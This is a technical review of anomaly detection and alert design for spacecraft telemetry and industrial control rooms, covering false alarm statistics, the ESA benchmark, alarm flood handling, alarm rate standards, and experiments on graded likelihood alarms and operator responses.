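A false alarm rate that is negligible for one channel becomes a burden across a spacecraft. With 1,000 channels tested every minute and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is

1,000 × 1,440 × 0.0001 = 144 false alarms a day

or one every ten minutes. The satellite engineers who worked with Liu and colleagues investigated about 20 alarms a day in total.

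*Scalable Architecture for Anomaly Detection and Visualization in Power Generating Assets* (Jain, Tailor and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in jet engines and gas turbines. If ten sensors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 1,000 channels would require a limit of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 for each channel. A detector with that limit would miss many real but moderate deviations.

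False discovery rate control, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged channels instead. It works as follows:

1. For each of the m channels, calculate a p-value, the probability of an error at least this large in normal operation.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last position i in the list where the p-value is at most (i/m) × q, where q is the share of false alarms to tolerate.
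4. Flag the channels at positions 1 to i.

If a fault disturbs 20 of the 1,000 channels and their p-values fall between 0.0002 and 0.0009, the Bonferroni correction flags none of them. With q = 5%, the limit at position 20 is (20/1,000) × 0.05 = 0.001, so false discovery rate control flags all 20. False discovery rate control therefore suits machines in which one fault disturbs several sensors at once.

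The method does much less to limit false alarms over time. When nothing is wrong anywhere on the spacecraft, every flagged channel is a false alarm, so setting the limit q to 5% only keeps the chance of flagging anything to 5%. At one test a minute, that allows false alarms in 72 minutes of every day on average. Cutting this to one minute in ten days would require a q of about 0.00007, and the method would then need very strong evidence to flag a fault that shows in a single channel.

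The method also needs accurate p-values. If software estimates them by comparing each error with 2,100 past errors, the smallest it can produce is about 0.0005, ten times the Bonferroni limit above. Extreme value theory can extend the estimates to rarer errors, but the uncertainty about the tail still applies. Correlated channels also complicate the method, because its basic form assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. Jain and colleagues tested their system on simulated data for 100 machines with 1,000 sensors each and report significantly fewer false alarms, but they do not give a figure.

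### The European Space Agency benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues worked with spacecraft operations engineers to decide what a good detector should do. They ranked the engineers' needs as follows:

| Priority | What the engineers wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few false alarms, together with detection of real anomalies | False alarms take effort to resolve and deter operators from using the system |
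| 2 | The correct subsystems, then the correct channels | Subsystems give a shorter overview, and wrongly listed channels are worse than missing ones |
| 3 | One detection per anomaly | Repeated alerts annoy and confuse operators almost as much as false ones |
| 4 | An accurate start time | Operators may dismiss an alert as false if it comes before they can confirm anything |
| 5 | An accurate duration | Less important on the ground, and the end of an anomaly is often hard to determine |

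The benchmark compares detectors on one priority at a time and moves to the next only if they tie, so a detector with many false alarms can't make up for them with good timing. To score start times, Kotowski and colleagues surveyed engineers and turned the answers into a curve, in which a detection's value falls steeply if it comes before the anomaly starts and more slowly if it comes moderately late.

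This ranking applies to satellites monitored from the ground. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, explain that operators can tolerate some missed anomalies because the spacecraft's own software provides basic protection. For a vehicle without such protection, missed anomalies and late alerts would matter more.

The main measure for the first priority is the F0.5 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

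F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and one extra false alarm lowers it as much as four extra misses. A detector that finds 60 of 100 anomalies with 10 false alarms scores 0.79, while one that finds 80 with 60 false alarms scores 0.61.

The benchmark counts whole events, and any overlap with a real event counts as a detection. A detector that flagged the entire mission as one long event would have perfect precision under that rule alone. Kotowski and colleagues therefore multiply precision by the true negative rate, which is the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged.

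The benchmark covers 14 years of one mission and 3.5 years of another. On all monitored channels of Mission 1, the best detector was an adapted version of Telemanom. It found 87% of the events, but its precision was only 5%, which gave it an F0.5 of 0.061. On Mission 2, the best detector was a simple rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from its channel's mean. Its F0.5 was 0.241, higher than that of either neural network in the test. Scores were much higher on small, hand-picked groups of channels, at 0.786 and 0.949.

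Some of the events are what Kotowski and colleagues call rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres and resets. These make up 613 of the 644 events in Mission 2, and the main scores count detecting them as correct. An operator who already knows the schedule gains little from an alert about a manoeuvre, so a high score on that mission is weak evidence that the alerts are useful.

### Results from 2026

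The highest scores since then come from tests under favourable conditions. Goetze and colleagues used only the six selected channels of Mission 1. Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, used all the monitored channels but trained their detector on labelled anomalies from the same mission, which a new spacecraft doesn't have. In a public competition, their detector came first on the 35% of the test data used for the provisional ranking and third on the rest.

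Alcarria and colleagues tested their detector under conditions closer to the start of a real mission. It trains on one month of unlabeled data and then checks the next month for anomalies, so it can be used from the mission's second month.

| Study | Data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetze and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 |
| Allegrini and Pompei | Mission 1, provisional ranking | – | – | 0.931 |
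| | Mission 1, final ranking | – | – | 0.853 |
| *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* | Mission 1, all channels | 0.832 | 0.627 | 0.781 |
| | Mission 2, all channels | 0.243 | 0.687 | 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, month by month | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| | Mission 2, month by month | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different channels, training data and test periods. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* also omits the correction for flagged normal time. Its two rows show the best of five detectors on each mission. The detector that did best on Mission 1 scored only 0.172 on Mission 2, so a good result on one spacecraft doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

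Scores of about 0.70 on both missions are a large improvement on 0.061 and 0.241, even allowing for the different test. The Mission 1 detector still missed about six in ten events. The Mission 2 detector had a true negative rate of 0.801, so it flagged about a fifth of normal time. A dashboard that coloured every flagged stretch would show warnings for almost five hours of an average normal day. The event count can hide how much time was flagged because Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart. They also used a different type of detector for each mission and justified the choice by analysing the complete data, which operators in the second month of a mission would not have.

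Goetze and colleagues also reduced their detector's memory use from about 2 megabytes to 59 kilobytes, small enough for a miniature satellite. Its F0.5 fell to 0.888. A detector on board can examine readings that the spacecraft never transmits, so it may flag an event that the plots on the ground do not show. The spacecraft would then need to send the relevant readings with the alert.

### What the display needs from the detector

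Kotowski and colleagues require a detector to make a definite decision, normal or anomalous, because a continuous score alone does not tell operators when to act. The dashboard needs more than that decision to help them investigate. For the event in the worked example, the detector could pass on this record:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Tank temperature 2, thermal subsystem | Opens the right plot |
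| Start | 14:01 | Lets operators compare the event with commands and other events |
| End | 14:13, or "continuing" | Shows whether the anomaly is still present |
| Score | 2.0, from a peak of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.25 | Helps operators sort events and see why this one crossed the threshold |
| Contributing signals | Heater current, tank pressure | Suggests which plots to open next |
| Data quality | 2 of 13 readings filled in | Warns that missing data may have caused the alert |

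It is also useful to send the forecast to the dashboard, so it can plot the expected values beside the actual ones. In MTV, engineers can display the prediction errors to see why the software flagged an event.

Operators should treat the list of contributing signals as leads to investigate. On all channels of Mission 1, the best F0.5 in the benchmark was 0.689 for naming the affected subsystems and 0.477 for naming the affected channels. Pruning made the adapted Telemanom's alerts more precise but lowered both scores.

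The data quality field matters because detectors usually work on readings that software has already placed on a regular time grid. None of the 20 detectors that Kotowski and colleagues considered could handle irregular sampling directly. A detector is then no better than an operator at telling a filled gap from a steady reading, which may lead to many false alarms. The software that fills the gaps therefore has to record which readings it added and send that record to the dashboard with the event.

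## Designing the alert panel

The alert panel determines which of a detector's events the operator sees first, which make a sound and which stay in the background. Most of the evidence on panels comes from nuclear and chemical control rooms, where one panel may cover more than a thousand alarms.

### From arrival to clearing

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the alarm system of a research simulator in Halden, Norway. When a reading crosses its limit, the system can wait briefly to check that the condition persists. It then adds a line to a list, showing the time, the component, the limit, the current value and the consequence. The delay prevents alerts caused by momentary fluctuations, but it also postpones real ones.

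Each alert needs a priority based on how bad the outcome would be and how soon the operator must act. The detector's severity score can't supply this because it only measures how unusual the signal is. A small, steady pressure drop in a fuel tank is more urgent than a wild reading from a spare thermometer. The Halden system used magenta for alarms about critical safety functions, red for first priority and yellow for second. In one version of the display, alarms from the same component shared a tile, so operators could quickly see which component had a problem.

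First- and second-priority alarms had different sounds. The second-priority sound stopped by itself, but the first-priority sound continued until an operator silenced it. A blinking asterisk marked each unacknowledged alarm. Operators at Halden could acknowledge several alarms at once, but only those on the screen. Acknowledging an alarm means only that someone has seen it, so a panel should make silencing, acknowledging and clearing separate actions.

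Shelving hides an alert for a limited time, for example while a broken sensor is waiting to be repaired. A shelved alert should reappear automatically when the time is up. The panel should also show how many alerts are shelved and who shelved them, or the next shift may assume that everything is working normally.

When a reading returned to normal, the Halden system turned the alarm white and kept it until an operator removed it, so a brief fault stayed on record even if nobody saw it happen. A reading that hovers around its limit can raise and clear the same alert dozens of times. To prevent this, the panel can use a separate limit for clearing, for example raising the alert at 50 °C and clearing it only below 47 °C.

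### How one fault becomes a flood

These steps work for one alert at a time. In the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms came on in the control room. According to O'Hara and colleagues' summary of the official inquiries, the alarms were in almost random positions, and some important ones were outside the operators' direct view and sounded the same as minor alarms. The inquiries also found that a single button silenced every alarm and stopped all the lights from flashing, so operators who silenced the noise lost the flashing that marked new alarms.

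One fault can cause a flood because its effects cross limits in many channels. Suppose the pump that circulates coolant through a rover stops at 14:00:

| Time | Alert |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Coolant pump stopped |
| 14:00:02 | Coolant flow low, sensor A |
| 14:00:02 | Coolant flow low, sensor B |
| 14:00:05 | Radiator valve opened automatically |
| 14:00:40 | Coolant pressure low |
| 14:02:10 | Battery temperature high |
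| 14:02:50 | Motor controller temperature high |
| 14:04:30 | Battery temperature very high |

Duplicate removal merges alerts that report the same condition. The two flow alerts become one, and "battery temperature very high" replaces "battery temperature high", which leaves six alerts. The merged flow alert has to stay open until both sensors recover. If the sensors are on separate branches of the pipe and the panel clears the alert when sensor A recovers, operators will not notice a blockage in the other branch.

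Suppression by operating state hides alerts about conditions that are normal for the machine's current state. Low flow and low pressure are normal when the pump is off, and the valve's opening requires no action. Hiding these leaves the alerts for the stopped pump, the hot battery and the hot motor controller. First-alert marking then highlights the stopped pump as the probable start of the chain.

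Now suppose that coolant began to leak at 13:59:50 and the pump's automatic protection shut it down when the pressure fell. The pressure sensor reports only once a minute, so its alert arrived 40 seconds after the pump's. The panel marks the pump's alert as the first, and the suppression rule hides the pressure alert, the only one that could reveal the leak. An operator might restart the pump and lose more coolant. A safer rule would suppress the pressure alert only while the reading stays within the normal range for a stopped pump.

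The damage from a bad rule depends on what happens to the alerts it removes. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish three options:

- Filtering deletes the alerts.
- Suppression moves them to a list that operators can open.
- Dynamic prioritization shows them on a separate low-priority list.

The operator in the example could not find the pressure alert if the panel filtered it out, but if the panel suppressed it, a line such as "3 alerts hidden" would at least prompt the operator to look.

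Removing alarms does not reliably help operators notice faults. In a 1985 Halden experiment by Baker and colleagues, reviewed by O'Hara and colleagues, seven two-person crews worked through 12 simulated scenarios. Filtering removed about half the alarms. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of those late in one, and filtering made little difference.

In a study for Mitsubishi, Fujita got better results for second faults. Nine crews of three identified the first fault no faster with the new system than without it, but noticed the second significantly sooner in three of four scenarios. The system coloured less urgent alarms yellow or green instead of deleting them, which may partly explain the difference. In a third study, Fink and colleagues hid the alarms that normally accompany a reactor shutdown, which halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed. One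 operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

### Fixed tiles and scrolling lists

A tile has a permanent place on the panel and lights up when its alarm is active, so experienced operators can recognise an alarm by its position without reading it. A list shows only active alarms and has room for times and values, but new lines push older ones out of view. In an experiment by Kragt, 24 chemical plant trainees performed worse with a list than with tiles, and the gap widened as alarms became more frequent. Some Canadian nuclear plants that relied on lists moved back towards tiles because the lists became unmanageable when something went wrong.

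O'Hara and colleagues set out to separate the effects of the display from those of alarm reduction. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in six crews of two on the Halden simulator, which closely resembled their own plant. The experiment varied three features:

- **Display:** about 1,400 alarms as tiles on eight screens; a small set of tiles for key alarms combined with lists; or alarms built into diagrams of the plant, also with lists.
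- **Reduction:** none; removal of nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about 50%; or removal of nuisance and redundant alarms, which cut it by about 75%.
- **Treatment of the removed alarms:** suppression or a separate low-priority list.

The researchers tested eight combinations of these features. Each crew ran one simple and one complex scenario with each combination, for a total of 96 runs. The simulator paused three times per run for questions about the state of the plant and ratings of workload.

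Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. None of the features had a significant effect on an index of how well the crews kept the plant under control. The features had a few effects on scores for task performance, workload and situation awareness, but most of these depended on the scenario's complexity. O'Hara and colleagues counted results as significant at p < 0.1 and ran many tests, so they warned that some effects would be due to chance.

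The researchers attribute the small differences to good design in all the conditions and to the operators' skill at switching between sources of information. All six crews succeeded, which also left little room to measure an improvement. The experiment included no deliberately poor design, so the results don't show that every layout would work. It also left out a display with lists alone, which they had ruled out based on earlier studies.

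The operators' preferences were much clearer:

| Option | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key tiles with lists | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiles for all alarms | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Alarms in plant diagrams, with lists | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 75% reduction | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% reduction | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| No reduction | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Operators wanted tiles early in a disturbance, to see which parts of the plant were in trouble. Later they wanted the list, because the order of the alarms helped them work out what had started it. When the list grew beyond one screen, most stopped scrolling and used the other displays. Nearly all preferred suppression to a separate low-priority list, which they thought might distract them or be mistaken for the main one. But several worried that the strongest alarm reduction could hide something important, and one favoured it only if its logic was 100%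 correct.

These comments suggest that a dashboard should show a few critical alerts in fixed positions, with a time-ordered list beside them. The evidence for this layout is mainly user preference. A trial reported in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* also found that a design's effectiveness can depend on the operator's strategy for responding to alarms.

### Filtered alarms with less experienced operators

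Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, found a measurable benefit from filtering alarms, but with far less experienced people. They analysed data from 87 participants, most of them chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, and a second had a system that filtered out non-critical ones. A third had the same system with procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth also had an AI adviser that detected the fault early and suggested steps to recover.

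Each participant faced three fault scenarios. In the hardest, a cooling failure caused an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with filtered alarms and paper procedures made significantly fewer errors in this scenario than the group that saw every alarm (p = 0.034). This was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and chance alone would produce about one p-value that small, so the result needs repeating. The AI adviser made people faster in the two easier scenarios, but neither it nor the on-screen procedures significantly changed the error rate in any scenario.

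Amazu and colleagues also trained two models to predict errors from the simulator's logs. The better one, a Bayesian network, was right in 89.5% of cases, compared with about 72% for always predicting "no error". In both models, the strongest predictors were the scenario and the number of alarms. The time people took to make their first control action did not help predict errors.

The study found a link between the number of alarms and errors, but it doesn't show that a dashboard could use that number as an early warning. The models used the number of alarms over the whole scenario, and in the hardest scenario an error meant that the reactor had set off a further alarm for very high temperature, so the count is partly a result of the error.

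The models also gave different estimates of each group's chance of success during the flood:

| Model | All alarms | Filtered alarms | Filtered, on-screen procedures | Filtered, on-screen procedures, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The group with unfiltered alarms came last in both rankings, but the rankings differ everywhere else. The study therefore gives some support to filtering, but it can't establish whether the added tools help or hinder during a flood of alarms.

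### Targets for alarm rates and priorities

The most widely used targets come from EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA, the International Society of Automation. EEMUA publishes its targets in a guide known as EEMUA 191. ISA's standard, ISA-18.2, provided the basis for the international standard IEC 62682. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives these figures for alarms per operator:

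| | EEMUA | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, per ten minutes | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset | Under 10 in the first ten minutes is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 in any ten minutes |
| High, medium and low priority | 5%, 15%, 80% | 5%, 15%, 80% |

In the previous section's example, false alarms alone from 1,000 channels would use up an allowance of one alarm every ten minutes. Many plants exceed that rate. A study of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, and a British government study found five.

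In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, engineer and co-author David Strobhar said that the EEMUA targets were consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 relied on the same numbers. A consortium of plant operators and equipment vendors then paid Louisiana State University to test the targets.

In the first experiment in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Uhack calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms severe. At 20 alarms, students did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time.

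The second experiment tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers in one-hour sessions, with 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Participants took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At the slower speed, handling 30 alarms one by one would take 13 minutes, and a backlog did form. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Grouping alarms by priority did not help significantly this time, although 80% of the professionals preferred it.

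Grouping may have helped the professionals less because their urgent alarms were rare enough to stand out without it. Only 5% of their alarms were high priority, compared with a third of the students'. At the highest alarm rates, the professionals received 1.5 high-priority alarms per ten minutes and the students almost seven.

Both experiments tested people who had little to do except answer alarms, so the results are an upper limit on how many alarms an operator can handle. An operator who also has to plan a rover's route or talk to a field crew will handle fewer. The targets look cautious beside these results, which is reasonable for people with other duties, but the exact numbers rest on judgement. The experiments also didn't test whether 5%, 15% and 80% are the best shares.

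### Why operators ignore alerts

A low alarm rate doesn't ensure that operators act on each alarm. If most alerts are false, ignoring them can be the rational choice. Responding is worthwhile when

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless response

When only 10% of alerts are correct (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 10%), acting on every alert is justified only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless response. Misses are usually that much worse for operators of spacecraft and reactors, but often not for participants in laboratory experiments.

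In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested 256 students in four experiments. The students checked containers of a chemical product using an alarm while doing arithmetic as a second task. The alarm always had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The researchers varied how often containers were faulty to produce positive predictive values (PPVs) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so misses and false alarms carried the same penalty.

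In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was real. By the second half, students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are real) of 10% responded to only about 16% of them, while those with a PPV of 70% or 90% responded to almost all. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring 100 alarms would earn 160 points, and responding to all of them would lose 160.

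In the second experiment, 80 students could check each container, which took about eight seconds. The habit of ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even at a PPV of 10%, students checked most alarms, and they made the right decision on 98% of them. The checks took time from the arithmetic task, and students with PPVs of 50% or less completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

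In the third experiment, lengthening the check from eight seconds to about 14 changed little. In the fourth, the researchers restored the eight-second check but added another task. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Being able to check an alarm therefore helps most when the operator has time to do so. On a dashboard, one click on an alert should open the relevant plots.

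Misses affected the students differently. When students could check the signals, they checked almost none of the "normal" ones if 98% of these were correct, but about 40% if 93% were correct. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms also made students rely less on "normal" signals, but they had not designed the experiments to detect such an effect.

In an experiment reported in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and how willing they were to take silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The measures were response times and how much evidence people required before acting. Misses affected only people's reliance on silence. False alarms may therefore do more harm than the ignored alerts alone suggest, because operators also spend effort watching for problems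 that the system would have reported.

Field evidence is less consistent with the laboratory results. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied the alerts that warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the real ones or responded later. Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft's positions on their screens, and a missed conflict could be catastrophic. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment could not check alarms, and they lost two points for a miss. The same false alarm rate may therefore lead to different levels of neglect in different settings. The field study doesn't show that false alarms are harmless to operators who are overloaded or cannot check them.

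### Escalating in stages

A staged alert starts quietly and becomes more insistent if the problem grows or continues, so that small deviations do not each interrupt the operator loudly. Its stages depend on how far and for how long a signal exceeds a threshold, whereas the levels of a likelihood alarm show how probable a real event is.

The wildlife drone interface by Kline and colleagues has three stages, which depend on the share of animals with their heads up:

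1. At half the pilot's threshold, the indicator turns yellow without a sound.
2. Above the threshold, it turns red and a single chime sounds.
3. If the share stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt flashes.

With the default threshold of 0.3, one raised head in a herd of four gives a share of 0.25 and a yellow indicator, while two give a share of 0.5 and a red indicator. In small herds, a single misclassified animal can therefore change the indicator's color, and the classifier's reported accuracy for raised heads is 70%.

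To avoid alerts from isolated errors, the software waits until the share has exceeded the threshold in three consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, that takes only a tenth of a second, so a slightly longer error will still trigger the chime. Slower computers analyse only every 40th frame, so the same rule takes almost three seconds. A rule defined in seconds would behave the same way on fast and slow computers.

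Kline and colleagues intend the stages to prevent alert fatigue, but their replay of recorded missions did not test this. The simulated pilot reacted only when the share passed the threshold, so a single red alert would have produced the same projected benefit. Real pilots might use the yellow stage to slow down early, or see it so often that they stop noticing it. To find out, researchers would need to have pilots fly comparable missions with staged and single alerts, and record missed disturbances, needless retreats and response times.

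## Alerts graded by likelihood

A binary alarm gives the same signal for a reading slightly above its threshold as for one far above it, although the second is much more likely to come from a real event. A likelihood alarm adds one or more thresholds, each with its own signal. In the usual three-level design, green means normal, yellow means an event is possible, and red means one is probable.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alerts graded by likelihood in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal", and an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so later and larger experiments carry more weight.

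### How a second threshold splits the alerts

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with two, three and four levels in a simulated chemical plant. A detector checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.7 in all three systems. The first threshold was also the same, and so low that 68 containers set off an alert. The published totals and positive predictive values (PPVs, the share of signals with a real fault behind them) imply these counts:

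| System | Signal | Faulty | Sound | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red alarm | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| Three levels | Red alarm | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| | Yellow warning | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Four levels | Red alarm | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| | Amber warning | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| | Yellow warning | 6 | 28 | 18% |

The extra thresholds do not improve the detector. In every system, 29 of the 68 alerts are real, and the green signal covers the other 32 containers, one of which is faulty. The second threshold only sorts the alerts, putting about half of the real ones in a small group with few false alarms. If every alert counts as a detection, the hit rate is 0.97, the false alarm rate is 0.56 and d′ is 1.7. If only red alarms count, the rates are 0.47 and 0.03 and d′ is 1.8. The two d′ values differ only because the counts are rounded to whole containers.

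### How students responded to two, three and four levels

Wiczorek and colleagues randomly assigned 44 students to the three systems. For each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no information except the signal. Meanwhile, the students subtracted three-digit numbers to work out orders for chemicals. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container, whether a needless repair or a missed fault. Before the test, the students practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each mistake, and then learned the true PPV of each signal.

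On average, they repaired this many containers:

| System | Red | Amber | Yellow | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | – | – | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 28 of 68 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 29 of 68 |

The students with graded alarms ignored as many alerts as the other students, but they ignored the ones least likely to be real. Wiczorek and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that found the same pattern. Participants responded to about 70% of binary alarms, but in a three-level system they responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings.

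Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Neither missed faults nor correct orders differed significantly in number between the systems. The value of this improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and in a chemical plant or a spacecraft, missed faults are usually the more serious error.

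### When an alert is worth acting on

The cost comparison in the previous section also gives a cut-off for the PPV. If c is the cost of a needless action and m the cost of a miss, acting on an alert is worthwhile when

PPV > c / (c + m)

In the experiment, either kind of error lost a student 2 points, so the cut-off was 50%. The binary alarm's PPV was only 43%, so a student who ignored every alarm would have lost fewer points than one who obeyed every alarm. In the three-level system, the PPV was well above the cut-off for red alarms and well below it for yellow warnings, which made the right response to each much easier to see.

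If a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless action, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Every alert in the experiment is then worth responding to, including the yellow warnings with a PPV of 18%.

The published averages are enough to estimate the total cost of the students' choices. The students could not tell real alerts from false ones within a level, so the share of repaired containers that were faulty should have been close to that level's PPV. The estimates below assign a cost of 1 to each needless repair and include the one faulty container that received a green signal.

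| Response to the alerts | Needless repairs | Missed faults | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the binary alarm | 21.8 | 13.8 | 36 | 160 |
| Students with three levels | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 136 |
| Students with four levels | 8.8 | 9.8 | 19 | 107 |
| Repairing after red alarms only (three or four levels) | 2 | 16 | 18 | 162 |
| Repairing after every alert | 39 | 1 | 40 | 49 |

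If misses and false alarms count equally, acting only on red alarms is the best of these policies and acting on every alert is the worst. If a miss counts ten times as much, acting on every alert is better than acting only on red alarms. The students' habits with graded alarms would still produce a smaller loss than their habits with the binary alarm, but more than twice the loss of acting on every alert. Most of the loss comes from the warnings. Ignoring all 34 yellow warnings in the four-level system would produce a loss of 60, while acting on all of them would produce a loss of 28.

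The estimates suggest that four levels reduced misses by about four per 100 containers. With around 15 students per system, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a reduction of that size.

These students faced equal penalties, and they would probably have acted on more warnings if misses had been penalized more heavily, though they might still not have acted on enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite a large body of research in which people adjusted their decisions too little for the consequences of errors and the base rate, a tendency known as "sluggish beta". Studies found it in visual inspection, the reading of dental images and military target detection.

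The same rule determines when grading can change the right decision. Acting on alerts at a given level is worthwhile when m/c exceeds that level's ratio of false alerts to real ones. For yellow warnings, this ratio is 37/15, or about 2.5, in the three-level system and 28/6, or about 4.7, in the four-level system. If m/c is higher than the ratio for the system in use, an operator who can only act or not act should respond to every alert, so the colours make no difference to the decision.

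This result changes when faults are rare. Suppose that only one container in 100 is faulty and the detector and its thresholds stay the same. The PPV falls to 1.7% for the binary alarm, 14% for the three-level system's red alarms and 0.9% for its yellow warnings. With a cut-off of 9%, an operator with the three-level system should now act on red alarms and ignore yellow warnings, while an operator with the binary alarm should ignore it completely. Grading can therefore be valuable even when misses are serious, if events are rare enough.

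*Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamente, 2008) reports an experiment in which forty students flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and responded to engine alarms. Graded alarms made their decisions more accurate, especially when the probability of an engine malfunction was 10% rather than 90%. However, even 10% is far above the rate of serious faults on most machines.

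Software can apply the cost rule directly. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied it to alerts about network attacks, counting a miss as ten times as bad as a needless investigation. One policy investigated alerts with an estimated probability of at least 50%, and another used the 9% cut-off. With one of two detectors, the lower cut-off reduced missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 and raised needless investigations from 12,959 to 20,396, which cut the total cost by 83%. Part of the gain may come from a correction that Chowdhury and Tanvir made to the probabilities under the second policy. They also added a safety rule to investigate uncertain alerts (those between 45% and 55%), but it has no effect here because these are already above the 9% cut-off.

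All the analysts were simulated and followed the cut-off exactly, whereas real analysts facing 20,000 false alerts might become less careful or start ignoring them. Any estimate of the harm from a needless action therefore has to include the time it takes and any damage to later decisions.

The better way to present evidence can also depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that check work to relieve human reviewers. Giving the checker a detailed trace instead of none reduced its miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

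### Extra levels or a stricter threshold

An operator who can only act or not act, and has no information besides the alert, needs only one well-chosen threshold. In the 2014 experiment, acting on red alarms alone would have produced 18 errors. Acting on both red and amber alerts would also have produced 18, made up of 11 needless repairs and 7 misses. The fourth alert level therefore would not have reduced an ideal operator's errors, but the students made fewer errors with it.

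To explain this, Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that the students may have treated yellow as another kind of green, since they responded to most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones. That would in effect have turned the four-level system into a binary alarm with a stricter threshold.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding that binary alarm to the comparison. They gave each of 60 students one of four systems in the same simulated plant, again with a d′ of 1.7 and faults in 30% of containers. One system had three levels and another had four. The other two were binary alarms, one with the usual low threshold and a PPV of 43%, and a strict one with its threshold at the boundary between yellow and amber and a PPV of 69%.

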